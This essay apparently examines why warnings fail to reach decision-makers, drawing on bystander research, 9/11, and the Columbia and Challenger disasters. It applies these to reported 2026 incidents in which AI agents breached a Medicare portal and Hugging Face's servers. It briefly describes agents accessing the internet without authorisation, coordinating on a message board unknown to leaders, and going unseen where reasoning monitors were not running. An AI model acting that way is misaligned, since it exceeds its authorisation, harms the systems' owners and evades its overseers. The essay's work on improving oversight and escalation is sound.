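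In the smoke-filled room experiment, a group was less likely to report the smoke than a person alone, because its members saw one another staying calm and took that as a sign that nothing was wrong. Bystanders at a street fight can also see one another, but they can see the fight too, and the first person to step in shows the others that it is serious. An executive who receives a vague e-mail sees neither the danger nor anyone responding to it.

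### Colleagues and e-mail

Employees also hold back what they assume a colleague will say. *The Voice Bystander Effect* (Hussain, Shu, Tangirala and Ekkirala, 2019) used a workplace study of employees and managers, along with experiments, to examine why managers are often unaware of problems that everyone below them knows about. The more widely known employees thought a piece of information was among their colleagues, the less responsible each felt for telling the manager. This tendency was strongest where those colleagues got on well with the manager, presumably because it was easy to imagine one of them mentioning it.

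A problem that many people know about can therefore be less likely to reach executives than one that a single person has found. At an AI company, several reviewers may see the same flagged conversation, and each may assume that the most trusted reviewer has already told the head of security. The team lead did report the problem, but she wrote to more than one executive, so each could assume that another would deal with it.

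Two studies found that people are less likely to answer an emailed request when they can see that it also went to others. In *Private E-mail Requests and the Diffusion of Responsibility* (2002), Barron and Yechiam sent people at an Israeli university a simple question from an invented stranger, with either one or five recipients showing. About 64% of the lone recipients replied, compared with about 50% of those who could see four other addresses. Lone recipients also wrote longer answers and were about twice as likely to send a very helpful one. In *Electronic Helping Behavior* (2005), Blair, Thompson and Wuensch found that students were less likely to answer a request for help with a library search when many others appeared to have received it.

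Addressing a request to one named person seems to prevent much of the delay that comes from asking a group. Markey (2000), in *Bystander Intervention in Computer-Mediated Communication*, asked for help in 400 online chat groups. Help took longer to arrive when more people were present, but this effect almost vanished when the request addressed one participant by screen name.

Naming one person helps even more if that person has agreed to take responsibility. For *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander* (1975), Thomas Moriarty staged thefts on a New York beach. An actor left a blanket and a radio next to a stranger and walked away, and then a second actor took the radio. When the first actor had only asked for a light, 20% of the strangers tried to stop the thief. When he had asked them to watch his things and they had agreed, 95% did. They had made only a small promise to someone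 they didn't know, but each of them knew that the radio was now their responsibility.

### From strangers to executives

None of these experiments gave an executive a warning about a possible attack, and an executive's situation is very different from the participants'. Executives know one another and can call each other. Their job titles partly settle who does what, and they may have to explain their inaction to a board or a court. All of this should make them more likely to act than a student who has never met the other listeners and will never see them again. They also have days to respond rather than six minutes, so a slow start matters less.

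Other differences point the opposite way. The danger in the linked accounts is distant and doubtful, while the burdens of acting (an evening's work, an awkward call to legal affairs, the embarrassment of a false alarm) are immediate. An executive also has far better reason than a student to assume that a colleague is dealing with the matter. A head of policy who leaves a suspicious account to the head of security will usually be right. The trouble arises when a case falls between departments, as suspected misuse often does. Security may see a question about users, policy a matter for the police, and legal affairs a privacy problem.

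We can therefore infer little about a particular group of executives from the size of the laboratory effects, and the effect may be small in a well-run company. But addressing a message to one person takes no longer than addressing it to six, so it would be worth doing even if it kept only one warning in fifty from being ignored.

### The briefing of 6 August 2001

People at the top of a government can make the same assumption. On 6 August 2001, President George W. Bush received an article headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US" in the President's Daily Brief, the CIA's classified intelligence summary for him. The article reported that the FBI had noticed suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings or other attacks, and that the bureau was conducting approximately 70 full field investigations that it considered related to Bin Ladin.

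According to *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), the official US investigation of the attacks, Bush had asked his briefers several times whether any of that summer's threats pointed to the United States, and the CIA wrote the article with his questions in mind. Two analysts who worked on it believed it conveyed a current and serious threat. Bush told the Commission that he had found it historical and remembered thinking it "heartening" that 70 investigations were under way.

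A reader told that the FBI has 70 investigations open has little reason to ask who is dealing with the problem, but the figure was a poor guide to how many people were looking for a plot inside the country. In its notes, the Commission calls it a generous calculation. It included fundraising inquiries and counted each person connected with an investigation separately. One of the 70 concerned a dead person, and the FBI had closed eight others well before August.

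The Commission could not find anyone who had acted because of the article. The National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy, held no meeting about it. The Commission found no sign that the president and his top advisers again discussed a possible al-Qaeda attack inside the United States before 11 September. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said she had understood that the FBI had told its 56 field offices to contact their informants and step up surveillance of suspected terrorists. The FBI could find no record of such an instruction, only a more general message it had sent in April.

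Other warnings that summer had similar results. On 5 July, officials from several domestic agencies heard a briefing on the threat at the White House. They recalled being told not to pass the information on to their field staff, while an NSC official recalled asking them to "do what you can" with it. By either account, no agency received a task. Five days later, an FBI agent in Phoenix sent headquarters a memo about possible followers of Bin Laden at American flying schools. Its addressees included the managers of two specialist units, but neither manager saw it until after the attacks.

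The August article gave no date, place or method that anybody could have acted on directly, and nobody knows whether a clear order would have uncovered the plot. The Commission concluded only that the domestic agencies never mobilised, because they had neither direction nor a plan. One official responsible for the domestic threat could have asked the FBI what the 70 investigations were about, and would probably have learned within a day that the number was misleading.

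### The Medicare notification

When OpenAI told Australia in September 2026 about its agent's intrusion, it had no list of recipients and wrote to an inbox. The case is useful because the warning was true, the company had good evidence, and nobody seems to have wanted to suppress the warning after OpenAI sent it.

OpenAI's security team had documented the June breach by 12 August, 29 days before the company wrote to anyone in Australia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it had meant to give the agencies a detailed account at the end of its investigation.

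OpenAI had an obvious opportunity to raise the breach in between, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, on 1 September. Neither man mentioned it, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then. If he did not, a named owner inside the company could have told him before the meeting.

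OpenAI sent the e-mail to Services Australia's inbox for public tip-offs at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, Australian time. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* quotes the opening line, in which OpenAI reported "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity". The company recommended that "the team responsible for the service" investigate, and offered to brief the agency's security staff.

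The wording was accurate, but it read like a helpful stranger's message about a website flaw. A reader had to read further to learn that the sender's own model had used the flaw. The agency also had to work out who "the team responsible for the service" was. Whoever opened the message could reasonably think their job was to pass it to the right team.

Staff found the e-mail on Friday afternoon, nearly 36 hours after it arrived. According to Information Age, the agency had a Cyber Security Operation Centre that worked around the clock. A phone call to the centre could have got the report to an analyst on Thursday morning.

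The cybersecurity team began checking the claim on Monday 14 September, by which time staff were also securing the portal. Analysts in the operation centre kept checking overnight. On Tuesday the team confirmed the flaw with help from specialists who test systems by trying to break into them. The agency then notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that includes the national cyber security centre.

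The Prime Minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent its e-mail, according to documents tabled in parliament. Meanwhile, on 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, with six examples. Tom's Hardware notes that the Medicare breach did not appear to be among them.

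The agency had some reason to be cautious before Tuesday, because its inbox attracted hoaxes and a false report of a hacked Medicare server would have embarrassed it. But about four of the nine days came after the team had confirmed the flaw, when that doubt no longer justified delay. The technical staff had done what the e-mail's sender asked of them, but the sender had not asked anyone to tell the head of government that a foreign company's AI had broken into a public system.

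Services Australia also delayed taking up OpenAI's offer of a briefing. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that the agency first contacted the company for details on 22 September, twelve days after the e-mail. For most of that time, the agency was investigating the event without help from OpenAI, which had already been studying it for a month.

At a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's Jason Kwon explained why nobody had contacted a minister. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports him saying that staff "were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He agreed that this was a mistake. The company had sent an e-mail to one inbox, and according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon accepted that the breach might never have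 come to light without it.

The first of Kwon's two lessons was to report sooner, even with partial information. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, adds that the company promised to notify affected parties immediately and send them regular updates. OpenAI already seems to be reporting faster, since Kwon said it told the New South Wales government about a different breach within 48 hours.

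His second lesson was to use "all the right channels", so that several parts of government would know. That would have shortened the nine days, because the Prime Minister's office would have heard directly. But it could also recreate the team lead's problem on a larger scale. If an AI company writes to a health agency, a cyber security centre and a minister on the same morning, each may assume that another is leading the response. The company can still write to all of them, provided that every copy identifies who is in charge.

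This difficulty also arises outside AI. In September 2025 a network fault at Optus, an Australian telecommunications company, stopped people from reaching the emergency number, and three people died. *Australia’s telecom company sent outage alerts to wrong emails* (Muzaffar, 2025) reports that Optus sent its alerts to a government address that officials had phased out a week earlier. Nobody read them for more than a day. In the first alert, Optus put the number of affected calls at 10, when it was actually more than 600.

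Officials had told Optus about the new address in August, and the company had already used it for other incidents. Optus also copied the second message to someone in the communications minister's office, but the minister heard only the next day. In parliament, senators asked why nobody had been watching the old inbox. A senior official answered that the safeguard was for Optus to follow the rules. Each organisation could point to something the other should have done, which is common when nobody is responsible for a warning between the time it is sent and the time it is read.

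### One owner and an accepted handover

A warning needs an owner, the one named person who must decide what to do about it and answer for that decision. The sender should choose the owner based on what action may be needed. If someone may need to close five accounts tonight, the owner should be someone on duty tonight who can order that. The chief executive has the authority but is often a poor choice, because she may be unreachable and will probably delegate the matter to someone the sender could have approached directly.

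The owner also needs a deputy, who takes over automatically if the owner does not answer by a set time. The deputy should be a named person, not "somebody in security", and should know what that time is. Otherwise, the deputy will wait for the owner while the owner assumes the deputy has started.

The owner should then acknowledge the warning by restating it in a sentence or two. A read receipt shows only that somebody opened the message, and "Thanks, noted" doesn't show how seriously the owner takes it. A restatement exposes misunderstandings while the sender can still correct them. If OpenAI had telephoned Services Australia's security chief, and the chief had replied that there was "a potential vulnerability" in the portal, the caller could have said at once that an AI agent had already used it.

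*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) studied a hospital routine that includes this step. Nine hospitals trained junior doctors to hand over patients at the end of a shift in a fixed order, finishing with the incoming doctor summarising what they had heard. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%. The hospitals introduced the summary along with training, written forms and observation by senior staff, and the study compared periods before and after the change, so it cannot show how much the summary contributed. It does show that busy professionals can adopt such a routine without spending noticeably longer on each handover.

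The sender should remain responsible for the warning until the owner accepts it. This rule would have changed the Medicare case more than any other. Under it, OpenAI's security team could not have regarded the Australian government as informed at 2.42 on Thursday morning. The team would still have been responsible for an unaccepted warning, and somebody would have had to telephone by the start of the Australian working day. The rule would also have applied on 15 September, when Services Australia passed the matter to the Signals Directorate and somebody needed to accept the job of telling the Prime Minister.

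The named person may also refuse the warning. If an executive replies within the hour that it is a matter for legal affairs, her reply is unhelpful, but it lets the sender know that nobody is handling the warning yet. If she had not replied, the sender would have believed that someone was.

Other people can still receive copies, since they may know something that changes the assessment or may have to act later. The message should tell them that the copy is for information only, who the owner is, and that they should contact the owner if they have anything to add. Showing everyone the owner's name also gives her more reason to deal with the warning than if she had received it privately, because her colleagues know it is hers. *Be Aware to Care* (Van Bommel et al., 2012) found that people on an online forum helped less when many others were present. The pattern reversed when the researchers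 made participants feel visible, for instance by highlighting their names on the screen.

Giving the warning to one named person requires some preparation, but not an elaborate system. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and it could not have worked out from scratch whom to call at each one. A company needs a current list of duty contacts at the agencies it is most likely to warn, and an agency needs to publish a phone number that a person answers.

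### Readdressing the linked accounts

The team lead does not need to know any more about the five accounts to address her message properly. Suppose that the head of security is Ruth Keller and her deputy is David Lam. Leaving aside the description of the evidence, the message might begin:

> **To:** Ruth Keller, head of security
>
> **Copied:** David Lam (deputy); legal affairs; policy
>
> Ruth, I am asking you to take charge of a possible misuse case involving five linked accounts. Please reply by 6.30 this evening to say whether you accept it, and tell me in a sentence what you understand the problem to be. If I have not heard from you by then, I will telephone David and ask him to take it. I will remain responsible for the case until one of you accepts it. I am copying legal and policy for information only, and asking them to send you anything they know about these accounts.

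The chief executive and the heads of product and research are no longer recipients. They had no action to take that evening, and each extra name would have made it a little easier for Keller to assume that someone else was handling the warning. Removing them also keeps the details of five people who are probably students away from executives who do not need them.

If Keller writes back, "Five students sharing a subscription, I'll have a look next week", the team lead knows that Keller has not taken in the more serious explanation. A reply such as "Probably coursework, possibly five people dividing up an attack, and I have it from now" completes the handover. Everyone on the message then knows that Keller will decide what to do, even though Keller has not decided yet.

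### The single point of failure

An engineer might object that this arrangement depends on one person, who may be ill, asleep, overworked or wrong. Barron and Yechiam's results lend the objection some support. A lone recipient replies only 64% of the time, but if each of five recipients has a 50% chance of replying, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one replies is about 97%. Someone who wants to know whether a university has a biology department is therefore better off writing to five people.

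Sending a question to five people works because any of them can answer it. But few executives could close the linked accounts, and a reply from the head of research would not help. If only the head of security can order the closure, adding five other recipients lowers the chance that she responds, without any benefit. It is also doubtful that recipients decide independently, because executives who can see that the others haven't replied may all stay quiet, as the students did in the smoke-filled room experiment.

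Asking people one at a time keeps most of the advantage of asking a crowd. If the owner and then the deputy each have a 64% chance of responding when asked alone, there is an 87% chance that at least one responds, and adding a third person to the rota raises it to 95%. These rates are for strangers answering a trivial question, so a duty officer should respond considerably more often. Asking in turn is slower, because the sender has to give each person time to reply before trying the next. If the threat could materialise within the hour, the sender should telephone the owner and then the deputy without waiting for a reply between calls, and tell each of them which one is in charge.

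A deputy is less help when the owner answers promptly but decides wrongly, or has a reason to want the problem to go away. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege something like this, and OpenAI denies it. A single owner could suppress a warning more easily than a committee could, but an investigator would know who made the decision. In the Tumbler Ridge case, that is still in dispute more than a year after OpenAI reviewed the account.

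The risk is smaller if the organisation separates the power to act from the power to drop the matter. Either Keller or Lam could restrict the five accounts overnight without asking the other. Only Keller could close the case, and she would have to record her reasons where Lam and legal affairs could read them. An unnecessary restriction would keep five students off a chatbot for an evening, and Lam or legal affairs would have a chance to catch the more dangerous mistake of closing the case wrongly.

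## Expecting the ways leaders discount a doubtful report

Even after Ruth Keller accepts the five linked accounts and knows the decision is hers, she may conclude too quickly that the warning is minor. Discounting means giving a warning less weight than its evidence and stakes justify, and it seldom involves bad faith. HR Grapevine's *Employee indecision undermines workplace safety, Harvard Business Review data reveals* (2025) describes research suggesting that ambiguous risks are far more common than obvious ones, and that leaders are more likely to underestimate them. The team lead can learn executives' usual reasons for playing down a report and prepare for them before she writes.

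### The foam strike on Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. Just over a minute later, a chunk of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and hit the left wing. According to a NASA case study (2013), nobody on the ground or on board noticed, and staff found the strike a day later in a routine review of launch photographs. *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen* (Roberto, 2008) explains that the foam had made a hole in the front edge of the wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered through the hole and melted the structure from the inside. All seven astronauts died.

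For the two weeks in between, the evidence fitted both a fatal hole and a few damaged tiles. O'Reilly's *Making It Safe to Team* describes how Rodney Rocha, a shuttle engineer, became deeply concerned after watching the launch video, though it was too grainy to settle the matter. He hoped spy satellites could photograph the wing, but the Air Force would have had to authorise this.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for such pictures and at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage, according to an extract of its report published by Spaceflight Now. The first request went to Wayne Hale, a manager who held a Top Secret clearance and knew how to ask the military. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, checked with colleagues to find out who needed the pictures, found nobody with a formal requirement and had the effort stopped.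 Meeting transcripts examined by Spaceflight Now show that the management team never discussed the attempts to get pictures. The team unanimously accepted a hurried analysis that predicted, at worst, local tile damage that might need repair between flights.

Shuttle managers had assumed that nothing could be done if Columbia was damaged, and people who believe that have little reason to look for damage. Hal Gehman, who chaired the accident board, told Congress that bureaucracy had kept NASA from accepting a government agency's offer to photograph the shuttle, but that nobody knew whether the images would have changed the outcome, as Furniss reported for Flightglobal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) later set out a rescue and repair scenario that might have brought the astronauts home.

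*Facing ambiguous threats* (Roberto, Bohmer and Edmondson, 2006) uses Columbia as its main case and attributes NASA's ineffective response to group dynamics and cultural barriers. Harvard Medical School's *safety first* describes a workshop with Edmondson whose participants thought the setting had probably reinforced a natural tendency to play down a danger that might not be real. That explanation is fairly loose, but experiments and accident investigations have since made it possible to break the tendency into parts, each of which calls for a different precaution.

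### Softened bad news

People are reluctant to deliver bad news even when they are not to blame for it. In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser had students learn of a telephone message asking another participant, who had not yet arrived, to call home about either good or bad news. When he arrived, the students were much more willing to tell him which kind it was if the news was good. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, from keeping "mum about undesirable messages".

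The team lead did something similar when she told six executives that there was "some concerning activity" without saying what it was. The effect may be stronger in a company than among students who have just met, because an employee has to keep working for the person who receives the news. But reviewers are paid to report trouble, which should make doing so easier.

Small changes add up as a report moves upward. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of an attack at 20%, and each of three people who pass the report on makes the attack sound a quarter less likely. The chance will sound like about 8% to the executive, even though nobody has told an obvious lie.

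Columbia's engineers softened their findings in a briefing slide that the statistician Edward Tufte later analysed. In the title, they wrote that test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that the damage estimates probably erred on the high side. Near the bottom, in small type, they gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches for the pieces tested. The tests therefore provided very little evidence about a piece 640 times as large, and this should have been the headline. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wrote an e-mail calling the decision not to seek pictures wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it.

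A manager can guard against this by attaching the original report, in the reviewer's own words, below her summary so that Keller can compare the two. The manager should also spend ten minutes talking to the reviewer who is more worried, since someone who toned down a written report will often answer a direct question frankly. Asking for the worst plausible explanation helps because the reviewer then doesn't have to volunteer it.

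### The deaf effect

Even a blunt report may have no effect on its reader. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) examines decision-makers who carry on with a project after bad news because they fail to take it in, ignore it or overrule it. In a laboratory experiment, participants decided whether to continue a software project after someone reported serious trouble. When the person reporting was credible, participants considered the report more relevant, saw more risk and were less willing to continue.

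In later experiments, Lee, Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2014) found that it also mattered whether reporting problems was part of the messenger's job (*The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*). Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016) found that decision-makers paid more attention to an auditor they saw as a partner than to one they saw as an opponent (*Collaborative Partner or Opponent*). Participants in these experiments were judging invented business projects, so the effects may differ in size when lives are at stake.

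Leaders can reasonably give some weight to who sent a report, especially if they cannot check the evidence themselves. But the sender's rank or manner is a poor substitute for a record of being right, and a new reviewer with no reputation may well be the one who reads the decisive conversation.

Outsiders who reported security flaws to OpenAI in 2026 describe a similar response. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI in July that they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, replied that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. One researcher said, "We just felt like they were angry at us". Stuckey later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500.

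In September, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, an analyst there, told the newspaper that the report languished in the official programme until he contacted Stuckey and some friends at OpenAI directly. The second time, the same evidence came from someone the recipients knew. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company took immediate action on flaws that independent researchers raised.

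The team lead could ask a specialist whom Keller already trusts to read the evidence and add their name to the report. She should also briefly give the reviewer's experience, for instance that he has read several hundred flagged conversations this year and escalated four. Keller will probably respond better if she asks for help with a decision Keller must make anyway than if the report sounds like an accusation. These steps don't make up for an organisation where reports reach leaders only through personal connections, since the next reviewer may not have the right ones.

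### Anomalies that did no harm

When something goes wrong and nobody gets hurt, people can conclude either that they were lucky or that the problem is not dangerous. Organisations tend to draw the second conclusion, particularly when such incidents happen repeatedly.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber seals called O-rings failed in cold weather, and Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. As Roberto recounts, engineers had not expected hot gas to erode the O-rings at all. When they found slight erosion after an early flight, they treated it as an anomaly. The erosion happened again, but the shuttles kept returning, and engineers reasoned that the joints had enough redundancy to be safe. Over several years, they accepted larger and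 larger departures from the original specification.

Vaughan's account replaced a simpler one, in which a close-knit group talked itself into launching Challenger the night before. The conference call that evening involved 34 people, some of whom did not know one another. She argued that the decision made sense to the participants because of earlier decisions. If she is right, noticing the drift years earlier would have helped more than better discussion that night.

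Foam had a similar history. NASA's design rules said the tank must not shed debris that could endanger the shuttle. On Columbia's first flight in 1981, debris damaged the shuttle, and workers had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have struggled to clear the flight if they had known about the debris beforehand. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that staff increasingly regarded foam loss as inevitable with each safe landing. They came to classify the strikes as "in-family", meaning a problem they had seen before and believed they understood, and treated the damage as routine maintenance. The board also criticised NASA for relying on past success as a substitute for testing.

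Earlier safe landings were weaker evidence of safety than they must have seemed. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on six known flights before Columbia's last, and NASA had noticed the loss on only four of them at the time. Even if each loss had a one in four chance of destroying the shuttle, there was a 32% chance that four in a row would end safely (0.75⁴). The real danger may have been much smaller, but four safe landings were too few to show that.

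In experiments for *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Catherine Tinsley and Robin Dillon asked people to judge the manager of a spacecraft project. Participants rated a manager whose mission escaped disaster by luck about as highly as one whose mission simply succeeded, and well above one whose mission failed, although the lucky manager had made the same decisions as the manager whose mission failed.

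*How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), by Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, describes a simulation in which participants controlled a rover on Mars. All participants were told that a severe sandstorm was 95% likely and had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. About three-quarters of those who also heard that the rover had survived earlier storms chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others. Because both groups had been given the odds, the rover's past survival gave participants little reason to lower their estimate of the risk, though it might have if the odds were unknown.

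A familiar label can have the same effect within an afternoon. Roberto summarises the organisational theorist Karl Weick's study of the Mann Gulch wildfire, in which 13 firefighters died. The crew took it for a "ten o'clock fire", one they would have under control by ten the next morning. Their leader stopped for supper and another man took photographs, which made it harder for the rest to believe that this fire was different.

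A sender's description of a near miss affects how the reader responds to it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people became more cautious after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened, and less cautious if they saw it as one they had avoided. A report should therefore identify what prevented the harm last time. If a safeguard did, the reader has some reason for confidence and can ask whether it still works. If nobody can identify a safeguard, the lack of harm last time is little reason for confidence. It also helps to look up how the organisation first described the problem, before anyone had become used to it.

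### False alarms

People learn from near misses to see real dangers as harmless, and false alarms can similarly lead them to discount warnings. An executive who has already heard about a dozen suspicious accounts that all turned out to belong to students will probably read the thirteenth report less carefully.

The best large-scale evidence comes from tornadoes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that, after allowing for other differences, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

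Simmons and Sutter counted casualties without observing whether people ignored sirens, so something else about these areas may explain part of the result. Surveys have been less consistent. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) concluded from a survey in the southeastern United States that fears of a complacent public may be overblown. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and many people still take shelter, presumably because it takes only half an hour and they know why the forecasters were worried.

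Executives have more reason to tire of warnings than people in tornado areas, since investigating a report takes far longer than going down to a basement and a much larger share may be false. But the tornado evidence suggests two ways to keep their attention: making each report easy to check, and explaining false alarms afterwards so that they can see why the report was reasonable.

Some hospitals have tried to make it easy for staff to raise and check weak warnings. CBS News' *Facing Ambiguous Threats*, a summary of the article by Roberto and his colleagues, describes hospitals that list early signs of a possible cardiac arrest. A nurse who sees one of these signs calls a small team, which quickly decides whether the patient needs more attention. The article calls this brief but intensive check amplifying the signal, and nobody gets into trouble if the warning proves harmless. According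 to the summary, some hospitals have dramatically reduced cardiac arrests this way.

Stronger evidence is more mixed. In 2005 the MERIT study, a randomised trial in 23 Australian hospitals, found that such teams received many more emergency calls but did not significantly reduce the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. Later reviews have been more favourable. Hospitals can evidently get staff to report weak signals much more often, but this helps only if the team then does something useful.

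The team lead's simplest precaution is to keep a short record of what she has escalated and how each case turned out. She can then tell Keller that this is her third report of the year, that the first two turned out to be coursework, and that neither involved a shared payment card. This gives Keller a realistic idea of how often the team is right and a reason to read this report on its merits. Keller may remember the earlier false alarms even if she leaves them out.

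### Deadlines and the burden of proof

In ordinary safety work, the person who wants to go ahead must show that doing so is safe. When a deadline is close, the burden of proof tends to shift to the person who objects, who must show that going ahead is dangerous. When the warning is ambiguous, neither side can prove its case, so whoever bears the burden usually loses.

NASA had a formal way of putting the burden on those who wanted to fly. If managers classed a problem as an "In-Flight Anomaly", a specific part of the agency had to solve it before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the shuttle or crew. In October 2002, three months before Columbia's last flight, a piece of foam about a foot long came off the shuttle Atlantis's external tank. The group that analysed launch photographs recommended classing the loss as an anomaly. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation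 Board, NASA had classed every earlier loss it had noticed from that part of the tank as an anomaly.

This time managers declined. They asked the tank's engineers to find the cause and report by 5 December, although the next launch was due on 10 November. The report's due date then slipped until after Columbia's planned return, so NASA decided to fly two missions before it had an answer. The board wrote that managers had "become conditioned over time" not to regard foam as a danger. It also blamed the deadline for completing part of the International Space Station, which encouraged managers to keep flying. Senior officials had sent them a screensaver that counted down the seconds to that deadline.

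After foam hit the space shuttle Columbia, managers wanted proof that pictures were needed before they would ask for them, but the engineers needed the pictures to find out how serious the damage was. Dunbar and Garud argue in *Distributed Knowledge and Indeterminate Meaning* that the strike was hard to classify because staff were judging it by safety and the schedule at once. An unexplained impact that safety required them to investigate immediately could look like a repair job for after landing to someone concerned with the schedule.

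Challenger's engineers had run into the same difficulty 17 years earlier. Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, at first advised against launching in the cold. NASA officials challenged the advice, and after a private discussion the company's managers reversed it over their engineers' objections. Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, later testified that it had been up to them to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe. Their data were incomplete, partly because no shuttle had ever launched at such a low temperature, and in a normal review that gap would have been a reason to wait.

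A sender who knows that a deadline is near should mention it in the report, since an executive who is thinking about it will weigh it anyway. She should then ask what the executive would need to see to be satisfied that going ahead is safe. This shifts some of the burden of proof back to the executive without accusing anyone of putting the schedule first. It also helps catch circular demands early, because if the executive asks for evidence that can only be collected by taking the step under discussion, the sender can point that out. A standing rule can put the burden on whoever wants to continue, but it has to be in place before the sender needs it.

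Reporting early helps too. A company that learns of a problem a month before a launch can investigate and still launch on time. If it learns the evening before, any check means a delay, and the evidence will seem weaker to the people who would have to announce the delay.

### The signals before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI says its staff saw signs of trouble three times before its agents began breaking into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July 2026.

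| Date | Who saw it | What followed | Time before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | No public account of any escalation | About 6 weeks |
| 27 June | Responders and on-call staff | Testing continued | 2 weeks |
| 5 July | Leaders of the incident response | Repairs, after which testing resumed | 6 days |

Metz and Stone report in Bloomberg that the agents first accessed the internet without authorisation on 26 May, and that the internal team noticed. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* suggests that OpenAI then cut off the access. OpenAI itself describes the access as "disallowed", which may mean only that it was against the rules. In that case, perhaps nobody acted on the warning.

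OpenAI has not said whether the team reported what it saw, to whom, or in what words. The leaders who handled the July incident were unaware of the agents' message board. They may have received a softened report, a frank one that they failed to take in, or none at all. Each possibility would need a different remedy, and only the company's internal messages could show which one happened.

On 27 June, according to Axios, on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. Asking whether it needed to stop already favoured carrying on. They could have asked whether anyone had shown that it was safe to continue, which would have been much harder to answer. During a hacking test, it was also easy to treat hostile behaviour as "in-family", much as NASA had treated foam.

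OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in a blog post the same day that they "should have". Three groups had each seen part of the same problem within six weeks, and comparing what they knew would not have required foresight.

No outside investigator has published an account of how staff handled the signals in May and June. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the incident independently, but that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Most of what outsiders know about the earlier weeks therefore comes from OpenAI, whose own response is in question.

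On 29 September, The New York Times reported that two employees had also raised a more general concern months before the attack. In e-mails seen by the newspaper, they told top executives they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

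OpenAI executives replied to the employees, although the newspaper's headline says the company ignored them. According to the published account, the executives heard the concern and overruled it because of a deadline. Presenting the concern better might not have changed their decision. The employees were warning about a gap in monitoring and, as far as the account shows, could not point to any particular attack that would result. Executives could see exactly what they would lose by delaying, while the harm was still hypothetical.

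OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitors of models' written reasoning did not run on the tests involved in the attack. It says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, but even a less sensitive monitor would have had a better chance of catching the attack than no monitor.

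Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The New York Times that the company takes any security concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some AI development while it strengthened security. The Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people familiar with the matter, who say other employees had been warning senior leaders and the board about security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some staff came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. Most of these warnings concerned theft and spying by outsiders, so they were not early signs of the July attack. They may still have affected how executives read the e-mails, because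 after years of complaints and no known disaster, another complaint could easily seem routine.

OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann answered that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. Since the attack, OpenAI has introduced alerts that automatically page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can quickly show that the alert is false.

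### When discounting is right

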